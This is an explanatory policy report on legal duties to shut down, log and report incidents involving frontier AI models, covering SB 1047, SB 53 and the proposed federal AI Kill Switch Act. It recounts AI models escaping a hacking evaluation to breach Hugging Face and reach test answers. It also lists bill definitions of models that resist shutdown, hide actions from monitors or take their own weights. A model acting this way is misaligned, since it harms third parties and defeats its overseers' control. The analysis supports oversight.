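# Legal requirements for shutdown capability, usage logging and incident reporting in frontier AI regulation

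## What runtime control is and which laws would require it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, such as the latest versions of OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power or money used to train them. Runtime control is the practical ability to decide whether, for whom and how such a model runs, and to see what it does. A developer, the company that trains the model, has a great deal of runtime control while the model is only on the company's own servers, but almost none after publishing it for anyone to download.

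Legislators in several American states, Congress and the European Union have enacted or proposed three duties related to runtime control: to be able to stop a model, to keep records of its use, and to report when something goes wrong. By early December 2026, the reporting duty was law in several places. In the United States, the duty to be able to stop a frontier model had appeared only in a vetoed bill, a bill in committee and a set of recommendations.

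### How a model reaches its users

Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers that do nothing until someone loads them onto servers with specialised chips and supplies an input. The chips then compute an output piece by piece, a process called inference. An agent is a model that takes actions as well as answering questions. It runs inference in a loop in which a surrounding program describes the situation to the model, the model's output specifies an action, and the program carries out the action and feeds back the result. Whoever controls the servers can halt the model, and every agent that depends on it, by ending inference, but programs that an agent has already started on other machines keep running.

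Who can stop a model depends mostly on who holds a copy of the weights and who runs the hardware. Before release, only the developer does both. It can stop any use of the model by its staff or automated tests, and it can log whatever it chooses. If it rents its servers, the cloud company that owns them could also switch them off. The cloud company would normally see little of what the model was doing, and outsiders would see nothing.

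Most people use frontier models as a hosted service, through either a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive the outputs. Because the weights stay on those servers, the developer can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model for everybody. All usage also passes through the developer's systems, but some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the developer does not keep their prompts and outputs. A company that builds a product on the API (called a deployer in regulation) may also have thousands of users behind one account, and only that company can tell them apart.

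Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 shows that a developer may be able to shut down a model but not to choose which users lose access. The Commerce Department had placed export controls on the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Anthropic restored them later that month, when the department lifted the controls.

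Many businesses buy access to a model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The customer's account is with the cloud company, and the model often runs on that company's servers. The cloud company can cut a customer off directly, but whether the developer can do so depends on the contract and technical arrangement between the two firms. These also determine which records the developer receives. The prompts may stay with the cloud company, while the developer gets little more than usage totals for billing. In that case, an emergency stop requires both companies to act, and the developer, which understands the model best, may know little about how the customer was using it.

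A customer with very sensitive data, such as a bank or a defence ministry, may want to run the model on its own machines. The developer delivers the weights under licence, perhaps encrypted, and the customer runs the model, can stop it and holds the logs. The developer keeps technical control only if it built some in, for example through software that blocks the model from starting without a valid licence. If the customer's network has no outside connection, the developer cannot send a stop command or read the logs, and must rely on the contract and any expiry date it set in advance.

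Publishing a model's weights gives up the most runtime control. Anyone with enough hardware can then download the model, run it and alter it, and an altered copy is a derivative of the original. Each holder can stop its own copy, but nobody can stop them all, because removing the download page doesn't affect copies already downloaded and there is no central record of who is running the model. If a closed model's weights were stolen, its developer would be in the same position without having chosen it.

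A company in this chain may be able to stop a model's use without being able to detect when that use is dangerous. A developer can cut off a zero-data-retention customer in moments but may have no records showing that it should. A cloud company may hold detailed records of a model's use but lack the expertise to recognise dangerous behaviour in them. The law also treats forms of delivery differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), for example, covers only companies that offer a model to others through an interface, a hosted service or something similar.

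### Stopping, recording and reporting

"Kill switch", the popular name for the first duty, can mean two things. One is a shutdown capability that the company must build and maintain. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included this kind of duty. According to the summary on LegiPlex, a legislative database, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began to train a covered model. The other is a government power to order a shutdown, which is how CalMatters used the phrase when it reported California's recommendations of November 2026. The federal bill and the California recommendations contain both. Neither, as drafted or described so far, would let the government shut down a model directly. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Department of Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers'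 servers, and the company would carry out the order itself.

Effective runtime control requires both the technical capability to shut a model down and the legal power to order a shutdown. If a company can stop its model but no one can order it to, the decision stays with the company, which loses revenue by stopping. An order also achieves little when it is issued if the company never built the means to carry it out.

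The House bill would require several degrees of stopping, from suspending a single account, through ending inference, to shutting the system down. It also directs the department to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

Recording means keeping an event log, an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system did and who used it. The American bill uses the broader term "telemetry", which in engineering also includes measurements such as request rates and errors. Monitoring software can scan logs for signs of trouble while the model runs, and investigators can use them afterwards to reconstruct what happened.

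Through incident reporting, companies share that knowledge with a public authority. SB 53, which California passed a year after the veto, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties for noncompliance (Governor of California, 2025). CalMatters reports that California's panel now recommends shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The federal bill would allow 15 days after a company becomes aware of an incident.

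The duties depend on each other. Suppose an agent running under a customer's account begins to break into outside computers. If the developer keeps no usable record of the agent's actions, the victim will probably be the first to notice. The developer needs logs that connect the model to the account to trace the attack and close that one account. Otherwise its only safe choice is to withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June because it lacked a different piece of information. A government that wants to order a stop needs to hear about the attack while it is still happening, and an inspector needs records to check the company's claim that it has complied.

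The federal bill leaves a gap in this sequence. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue a shutdown order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, which the bill defines to include a model concealing its actions from a monitoring mechanism or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down. Either would be hard to establish without detailed records. Yet the bill would require a company to preserve telemetry only after an order arrives, and would not require it to create any beforehand. The reporting deadline has the same weakness, since a company that logs little will become aware of incidents late and can then report them late without breaking the rule. In any case, fifteen days is too long to wait for a report in an emergency, so an emergency order would have to rest on an earlier call from the company, a complaint from a victim or the government's own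 intelligence.

California receives incident reports under SB 53 but currently has no authority to shut a model down, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu. If a report reveals a danger, the state has to rely on the developer to act.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the attack came from two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which it was testing in an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the models found and combined vulnerabilities in OpenAI's research environment and Hugging Face's production systems, and reached a database that held solutions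 to the test. OpenAI had meant the models to attack only within the evaluation.

Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Nairametrics describes the bill as a direct response to such incidents. Its introduction closely followed OpenAI's disclosure, but its text may have been written before it, because the sponsor's copy is time-stamped 13 July, eight days earlier. Lieu also named Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a reason for the bill. California's response is more clearly tied to the incidents. In September, after the July breach and further escapes from test environments by OpenAI and Anthropic agents, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could require a kill switch and cover more kinds of incident. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies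 to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he had vetoed some of the same measures two years earlier.

### Where each instrument stands

Unlike the American texts, the EU AI Act attaches most of its runtime duties to high-risk AI systems, which it defines by their use in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or critical infrastructure, regardless of the underlying model. It sets separate, shorter requirements for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its nearest equivalent to frontier models. The Act calls the company that places a model or system on the market the provider.

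| Instrument | Main duties on runtime control | Who must comply | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Have the capability for a prompt full shutdown before initial training | Developers of covered models | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents to the state; publish a safety framework | Frontier developers; the framework duty falls on large ones | Enacted September 2025, in force |
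| New York RAISE Act | Report safety incidents to the state; publish a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Enacted, in effect from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to SB 53 | Frontier developers | Enacted |
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems: stop function, event logs, incident reports. Models with systemic risk: incident reports | Providers; some duties also on deployers | In force, but high-risk duties not yet applicable |
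| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Keep the ability to stop inference, cut off access and shut down; report covered incidents within 15 days; obey shutdown orders | Companies offering a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year | Proposed, in House committee |
| California recommendations, November 2026 | Demonstrate the ability to shut down; obey state shutdown orders; report critical incidents within 48 hours | Developers of large models | Not binding |

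The state laws in force or about to take effect are reporting and transparency laws. A California Assembly analysis calls SB 53 narrower than its predecessor and its approach light-touch. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports the federal bill, told Roll Call in July that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

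Congress may not close that gap soon. The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wants it passed before the session ends. If it is not, it lapses in early January and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The new House will be friendlier, because Democrats will hold the majority and Lieu will chair their caucus. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could make it into a final law, and President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

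California looks like the more likely place for a first binding shutdown duty on frontier developers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the Legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law", and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, CalMatters reports. A federal statute could still override such a law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill on frontier AI oversight, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in areas that include incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, is now reworking it to displace only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the change, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

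## The full-shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, passed both houses of the California Legislature in August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later, so it never took effect, but drafters can start from its text if California enacts a shutdown duty in 2027. The bill's shutdown duty took up only a few lines, and how much it would have required depends on definitions elsewhere in the bill, which legislators rewrote several times that year.

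### Which models the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". A new model qualified if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power for it cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as reasonably estimated by the developer. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth as many operations as the threshold. The bill would therefore have applied to the next generation of models.

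The two thresholds coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. As computing gets cheaper, the dollar threshold becomes harder to reach than the computing threshold. At half that price, a developer could perform almost 2 × 10^26 operations for less than $100 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing thresholds by regulation, but the dollar amounts would have moved only with inflation. The committee acknowledged that the Legislature might have to act again if models of this size became cheap and proved dangerous.

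Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, had its own thresholds. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on all the duties of its developer. Smaller fine-tuning projects carried no obligations. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, stressed in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could change the $10 million threshold.

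### What the developer had to be able to do

The bill required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began to train a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies, so the definition covered every copy on the developer's own servers.

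The early start matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it, as OpenAI's unreleased model did in the Hugging Face breach. SB 1047's definition did not depend on release. If the bill had been law and the models in that breach had met its thresholds, OpenAI would have needed a working means of stopping them throughout its test. The bill also set no end date for the duty and required developers to re-evaluate their shutdown capability every year.

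The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but not to suspend one account, slow the model down or disable a single capability. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users in June 2026 came close to a full shutdown, but a full shutdown would also have had to stop any copies running inside the company. The bill did not require developers to delete the weights, so they could restart a model later. Its definition of a full shutdown did not cover programs that an agent had already launched on other people's machines, unless those programs were copies of the model.

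The bill did not define "promptly", set a time limit in minutes or hours, or require drills. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that developers were free to choose their own method of shutdown. They did have to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and that guidance might eventually have established how fast a shutdown had to be. Several neighbouring duties asked only for "reasonable" protections or "reasonable care", but the shutdown clause had no such qualifier. A developer with no shutdown capability therefore could not have defended itself by showing that it had tried to build one, though a developer with a slow one could have argued that it was prompt enough.

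When carrying out a shutdown, the developer also had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose failure would seriously harm security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. The committee's June text did not include this clause. The clause did not forbid a disruptive shutdown or specify how much weight the risk should carry. It is in tension with "promptly", because a developer can weigh the effect on a hospital or power grid only if it knows that the hospital or grid operator depends on the model, and it may not know this about customers who buy through a cloud company. To satisfy both clauses, a developer would have had to map those dependencies in advance, which the bill did not tell it to do.

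The bill also required each developer to adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan for managing the model's risks, and to describe in detail the conditions under which it would enact a full shutdown. The bill listed no such conditions, so each company could decide how many to name. But a separate clause required the developer to implement the protocol as written and to put senior staff in charge of compliance. If a company wrote that it would shut down after losing control of a model, and then did not, it would have broken the law. The protocol could therefore require a company to carry out a shutdown, and not just to be capable of one, under conditions the company had chosen. The company could revise those conditions, but it had to publish material changes within 30 days, with redactions, and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

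The bill would also have prohibited a developer from using a covered model, or making it available, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer that discovered such a risk after release would have had to withdraw the model, but could still have run it for training and evaluation.

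### How the definition changed during 2024

| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop | How long the duty lasted | New models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April draft | The model and all copies and derivatives, on all machines in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | From before training until a "positive safety determination" | Over 10^26 operations, or performance similar to such a model's in 2024 |
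| 5 June draft | The same, but only on machines held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, and not where access came through a standard, non-negotiated licence | From before training until a "limited duty exemption" | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | "Any of": training, a covered model, and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | From before training, with no end | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million |
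| 22 August print and final text | "All of": training, a covered model "controlled by a developer", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | From before training, with no end | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million |

The shutdown requirement in the 8 April draft of SB 1047 covered the machines of "a person", but the draft did not specify which person. On a narrow reading, it meant whoever had the duty to shut the model down. On a broad reading, a developer that published its model's weights would have had to be able to stop copies running on strangers' computers, which nobody can do.

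The April duty to be able to shut a model down also lasted only until the developer made a positive safety determination. This was the developer's own finding that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. The developer could make this finding before training, if it expected the model to be no more capable than one already known to be harmless, or after training, on the basis of tests. A developer that misjudged a hazardous model could therefore have removed the means of shutting it down.

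Later that month, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an amended print of the bill, renamed the finding a "limited duty exemption". The 5 June draft made the exemption easier to obtain by lowering the standard of proof to "reasonable assurance". It also specified whose computers the definition of full shutdown covered. The definition now excluded copies under ordinary open-source licences, but it still covered a copy that a cloud company ran on its own cluster under a negotiated licence, even if the developer had no technical means of reaching it.

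The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the words "controlled by a developer" to the definition in its amendments of 18 June, at first only for derivatives. Open-source developers had complained about the shutdown duty for months, and the California Chamber of Commerce had called the June exclusions too hard to interpret. The committee replaced the test of who held the machine with one of who controlled the copy, which narrowed the duty more than any other change. The new test excluded published copies, because an unmodified copy is a derivative, and privately licensed copies that the developer could not control. The committee also explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, so a downloaded model need not contain a kill switch.

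In the same amendments, the committee abolished the limited duty exemption, partly because it asked developers to certify a model that did not yet exist, and partly because the bill assumed that models above the threshold were inherently risky. Every covered model would now need a shutdown capability for as long as the developer controlled it. The 2024 revisions therefore limited the duty to fewer copies but extended it to more models and made it last longer.

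The June wording still had two flaws. It defined a full shutdown as stopping "any of" the listed items, so a developer could have claimed to comply if it could halt only training. It also did not require that the developer control the covered model itself, so an opponent could argue that the developer remained responsible for the model wherever it ran. The 22 August version, which the California Legislature's comparison of versions shows beside the final text, uses "all of" and applies the control condition to both models and derivatives. The second change, which legislators made after 18 June, probably had little practical effect because most copies outside the developer's control already counted as derivatives.

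### The parallel duty on computing clusters

SB 1047 would also have given a second shutdown capability to the companies that rent out computing power. The March version already included requirements for both developers and the suppliers of their computing power, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The final text defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that could train AI, had very fast connections between them and could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. Running continuously at that speed, the smallest such cluster would need eleven or twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

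The duty applied when a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model. The operator then needed written policies and procedures for several tasks, including checking the customer's identity and implementing the capability to promptly shut down any resources training or operating models under the customer's control. Until June, the clause had not specified what the operator should shut down, and had required the capability "in the event of an emergency", a condition the final version dropped.

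If a developer on rented servers lost control of its model or refused to stop it, the cloud operator could have cut the power or network connection without the developer's help. The bill did not specify when the operator should do so, and it gave neither the state nor the developer a right to demand it. It also did not require the operator to write down conditions for a shutdown or consider the effect on critical infrastructure. The operator would have needed a contract that allowed it to cut off a customer on its own judgment.

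Coverage also had a gap, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A customer that rented only enough capacity for a modest service would probably have fallen below the threshold of resources "sufficient to train" a covered model, and the cloud company would then not have needed a shutdown capability for that customer. The text did not specify a period over which to judge whether a customer's resources met this threshold.

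### One model in three places

Suppose a developer spends $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and offers it through its own chat application and API. A cloud company sells access to the same model from its own data centres. A bank fine-tunes a copy for $200,000 and uses it to review loan applications.

The developer would have needed the ability to stop every copy running in its own service, including those that only its staff used, and the training of any covered successor. If it rented servers on a large enough scale, its cloud supplier would also have needed the ability to shut them down. The bill's requirements did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal government contract, so a defence agency's copy might have had to keep running.

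Whether the developer would have had to be able to shut down the cloud company's copy depends on whether the developer "controlled" it, a term SB 1047 did not define. If the cloud company only handled sales and billing while the developer ran the model on servers rented from it, the developer would have controlled the copy and needed to be able to stop it. If the cloud company held the weights and ran the model itself, the developer might have had only a contractual right to ask for a stop. A court could have treated a strong enough right as control, but the more natural reading is that this copy fell outside the developer's duty. The bill's duty on computing cluster operators would not clearly have covered it either, because that duty concerned models under a customer's control, and here the customers would only have sent requests to a model the cloud company controlled. The cloud company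 would also have had no duties as a developer, because it did not train the model. It could have switched the model off, but nothing in SB 1047 would have required it to keep that ability or plan for using it.

Whether the developer would have had to be able to shut down the bank's copy depends on where the copy runs. If the bank used the developer's fine-tuning service, the altered weights never left the developer's servers, and the requirement would have applied. Read literally, however, the final definition of a derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and the bank spent $200,000. The June text had no such minimum. Drafters seem to have copied the condition from the definition of a covered model, where it exempted small projects. In the definition of a derivative, it instead released the developer from responsibility for cheap modifications.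 A court would probably have worked around this. The bill instructed courts to read it liberally, and a fine-tuned copy might still have counted as a copy "combined with other software", or as a covered model in its own right, since more than 10^26 operations had gone into it.

If the bank had instead licensed the weights and run them on its own machines, the developer would not have needed the ability to shut down that copy. The bank would have had no duty either, because it spent far less than $10 million. Only a customer that fine-tuned above both thresholds would have become a developer, and it would have needed its own shutdown capability before it began fine-tuning.

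### Enforcement

The state Attorney General could have sued over a violation, but a developer would have risked a fine only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and only from 2026 onwards. The maximum fine for a first violation would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For the $150 million model above, those maximums would have been $15 million and $45 million. The court could also have awarded damages, including punitive damages.

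A developer that had not built a shutdown capability would therefore have faced no fine until harm occurred or was imminent. Calvin presents this as a deliberate concession to companies that feared premature enforcement. Before then, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, for example one ordering the developer to build the capability. But Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, a standard he calls high but reachable.

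The June version expressly listed a court-ordered full shutdown and deletion of the model and its weights as possible remedies. The August amendments removed both, but the final text still allowed injunctions and any other relief the court considered appropriate, so a judge could probably still have ordered a developer to stop a dangerous model. No state official could have issued such an order directly, so the Attorney General would have had to go to court first.

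Cluster operators faced much smaller penalties, which would be trivial for a large cloud company. They could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations.

Auditors would have done most of the routine checking. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to assess its compliance. The developer would have had to publish a redacted audit report and give the Attorney General the full one on request, and a senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. In June, the committee had planned to start audits in 2028, but to require a certificate from an accredited auditor before a model could be released. The final bill brought the audits forward and dropped the certificate, so a bad report would not by itself have kept a model off the market. An auditor who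 knowingly misrepresented the facts would have risked fines on the same scale as a cluster operator's. The auditor would have had to assess whether the shutdown capability existed, but the bill did not require anyone to demonstrate it on a running system. State regulations on auditing might have added such a test.

### The veto and SB 53

None of the reasons Newsom gave in his veto message of 29 September 2024 concerned the shutdown duty. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how a system was used, so that a large model would face strict standards even for basic functions, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He accepted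 that the state should act before a catastrophe happened.

Newsom's first objection does apply indirectly to the shutdown duty, which used the same definition of a covered model. Regulators could have lowered the computing threshold from 2027, but the fixed $100 million minimum would still have excluded cheaper models, however dangerous they became. This objection supports a different threshold but leaves open whether developers above the threshold should have to be able to stop their models. Newsom did not address that question in his veto message, but he took it up in his September 2026 order to state agencies.

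After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened an expert working group to propose a new framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The law that followed, Wiener's SB 53, has no equivalent to SB 1047's shutdown requirements for developers or computing clusters. A developer may describe shutdown arrangements in the safety framework it publishes, but SB 53 does not require it to have any.

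## Shutdown on government order: the AI Kill Switch Act and California's 2026 recommendations

Under SB 1047, a California official would have had to persuade a judge before stopping a dangerous model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and California's November 2026 recommendations, an official could order a shutdown without first going to court, and the company would have to obey the order while challenging it. Neither proposal is law. But the federal government had already brought about a shutdown in June 2026 through export controls, and the bill's sponsors cite this as a reason to create a dedicated shutdown power.

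### The export controls of June 2026

The Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users on 12 June, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order cut off only foreign nationals, but covered those inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Users in Britain lost access without warning.

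The order was a poor fit for the problem because an American could have exploited the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards as easily as a foreigner. The department restricted access by nationality because export law regulates who may receive a technology. Applying the restriction to employees may have made matters worse, since some of them could have been engineers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

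Alan Rozenshtein, whose Lawfare article Small Wars Journal summarises, argues that the episode showed the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, officials should use it. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement of their bill, also describes the use of export law as awkward. The bill would supply a standard and a procedure but would not limit the Commerce Department's existing powers, so an administration that could not meet the bill's conditions could still use export controls.

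### Which companies the federal bill covers

The House bill defines a "covered technology" as an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. SB 1047 used the same dollar figure but also set a minimum number of operations, and it relied on the developer's reasonable estimate of the cost. The House bill sets no such minimum and would have the Secretary of Homeland Security determine the cost. It may also count more spending, because "developed" could include failed runs and experiments, while SB 1047 counted only computing used in training.

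A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions. It must operate a covered technology or a system that incorporates one. It must offer others access through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. A software company that builds its product on somebody else's model could therefore qualify. The bill exempts anyone who operates or supplies a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

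The definitions are unclear about new or unreleased models. They plainly do not cover a company that uses its models only internally. But a large developer usually sells access to some models while it tests others, and in that case the text supports two readings.

On the narrow reading, the duties apply only to a model that the company offers to others and that earned $500 million in the previous year. That would exclude unreleased models and most new ones. For example, a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so its developer would have no duties for it until January 2028 at the earliest, when a successor might already have replaced it. On the broad reading, a company that qualifies through one model must be able to stop all its other models that cost enough to develop. The capability clause supports the broad reading because it refers to "a covered technology of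 such covered entity", and the definition of a covered technology does not mention release or revenue.

The broad reading better suits a law about the most powerful systems, but the sponsors' announcement counts against it by describing the bill as a response to incidents in which "a deployed AI model" goes rogue or lacks adequate safeguards. SB 1047 avoided the problem by requiring a shutdown capability before training began.

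The Secretary could settle the matter, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, what the models can do, how companies make the weights available, and the need to cover work that could advance AI capabilities in national security. The rule could therefore cover a cheap model with dangerous hacking capabilities, which would partly answer Governor Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 judged models by their size and cost. A Secretary who disliked the law could use the same power to narrow its coverage.

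### What they would have to be able to do

The bill would require covered entities to maintain the technical capability to take four actions:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that poses a risk of a covered incident, or of a breach of the law or the company's terms of service;
- shut the technology down.

Suspending a use pattern would mean blocking a type of activity, such as a series of requests typical of an automated break-in, across all accounts. Either the company or the Secretary could identify the account or pattern. This clause requires the company only to be able to suspend access, so the Secretary would still need an emergency order to compel a suspension.

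The bill does not define "shut down". It lists stopping inference separately, so shutting down must mean something more, perhaps halting the programs that run agents or taking the servers offline. SB 1047 expressly included training and derivatives controlled by the developer, but the federal bill mentions neither. A company could therefore argue that it does not need to be able to interrupt a training run, even one in which the model acts on outside systems.

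These duties would take effect only once the Secretary issued a rule imposing them, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment. The department would write the rule through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its civilian cyber-defence agency. Ninety days is very short for a federal rule on a technical subject, and CISA would also have to define the covered companies in that time. CISA would have 180 days from enactment to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down. If it used all the time allowed for both the rule and the standards, companies would have to comply for three months before seeing the standards.

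The bill does not limit how long a stop may take, and companies would not have to test their shutdown capability or demonstrate it to anyone before an emergency. CISA could investigate and subpoena documents, but the bill requires inspections only after an order. The government might not discover that a company's shutdown mechanism doesn't work until it tries to use it.

### What would permit an order

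The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- conduct by the model that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
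- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario include a model that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions without permission, or obtains unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the clause on deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. A coding agent that hid one action from a monitor could meet the definition, even if the action did no damage. So although an incident must already have occurred, the government could act on concealment or disobedience before any serious harm. But many minor malfunctions might also count, and the public would have to rely on the Secretary to treat them as minor.

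The bigger gap concerns dangers caused by people. If researchers discovered a reliable way to make a released model explain how to produce a biological weapon, the Secretary could not order the developer to withdraw it, because nobody would have died and the model would not have concealed anything or pursued a goal of its own. Theft of the weights by human intruders would not justify an order either, because the bill's example concerns a model that obtains its own weights.

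For the same reason, the bill would probably not have authorised a shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A way around a model's safeguards is not by itself a covered incident. Yet Rep. Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as a solution to the problems behind both that episode and the Hugging Face breach. In the same announcement, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, welcomes a power to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions a "credible risk" only in a list of graduated measures that the Secretary must consider when deciding what companies should be able to do. The Secretary can issue an order only under the stricter condition. If the sponsors want the government to act on a credible risk, they need to amend the clause that sets that condition.

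### Whether the Hugging Face breach would count

A covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because developers test whether models will deceive monitors or resist shutdown, and treating every case they find as an emergency would discourage this testing. But the Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation of hacking skills, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied.

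The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that is done in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses an adversarial method to find flaws. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports that OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled environment. If that is correct, the testing stopped meeting the bill's definition when the models reached the outside world, so what they did to Hugging Face was not red-teaming.

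The test environments may never have been controlled. According to a summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *Today's Show Will Be at 10:30 am Eastern Time*, Satya Thallam argues in Lawfare that the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic came mainly from misconfigured test environments rather than from models outsmarting the people overseeing them. A company that mistakenly leaves a test system connected to the internet can hardly claim that the environment was controlled, so the evaluation would never have met the bill's definition of red-teaming.

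The difficulty is that the bill does not define "or other structured testing". An evaluation with a set task and a scoring system is structured, whether or not its environment is secure. OpenAI could have argued that the models were still performing the evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, since they were looking for solutions to the evaluation's problems. The counterargument is that such a broad exclusion would make the controlled-environment condition pointless, because any test that failed the condition would qualify as "other" testing. A court would probably prefer a reading that gives the condition some effect, especially as the sponsors named this breach when they introduced the bill. However, an official who had to decide within hours would be acting on a disputed interpretation.

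The breach would also have to fit one of the four kinds of incident. Loss of control is the closest fit, but it requires the model to pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI wanted its models to solve the test, and they pursued that goal by means it had not authorised. The government could respond that breaking into another company was itself an unintended goal, or that the models had disobeyed instructions in a high-stakes context. Both arguments are reasonable, but the text should settle the point. Congress could remove most of the doubt by ending the testing exclusion as soon as a model affects a computer system whose owner has not agreed to the test, and by covering unauthorised methods as well as unintended goals.

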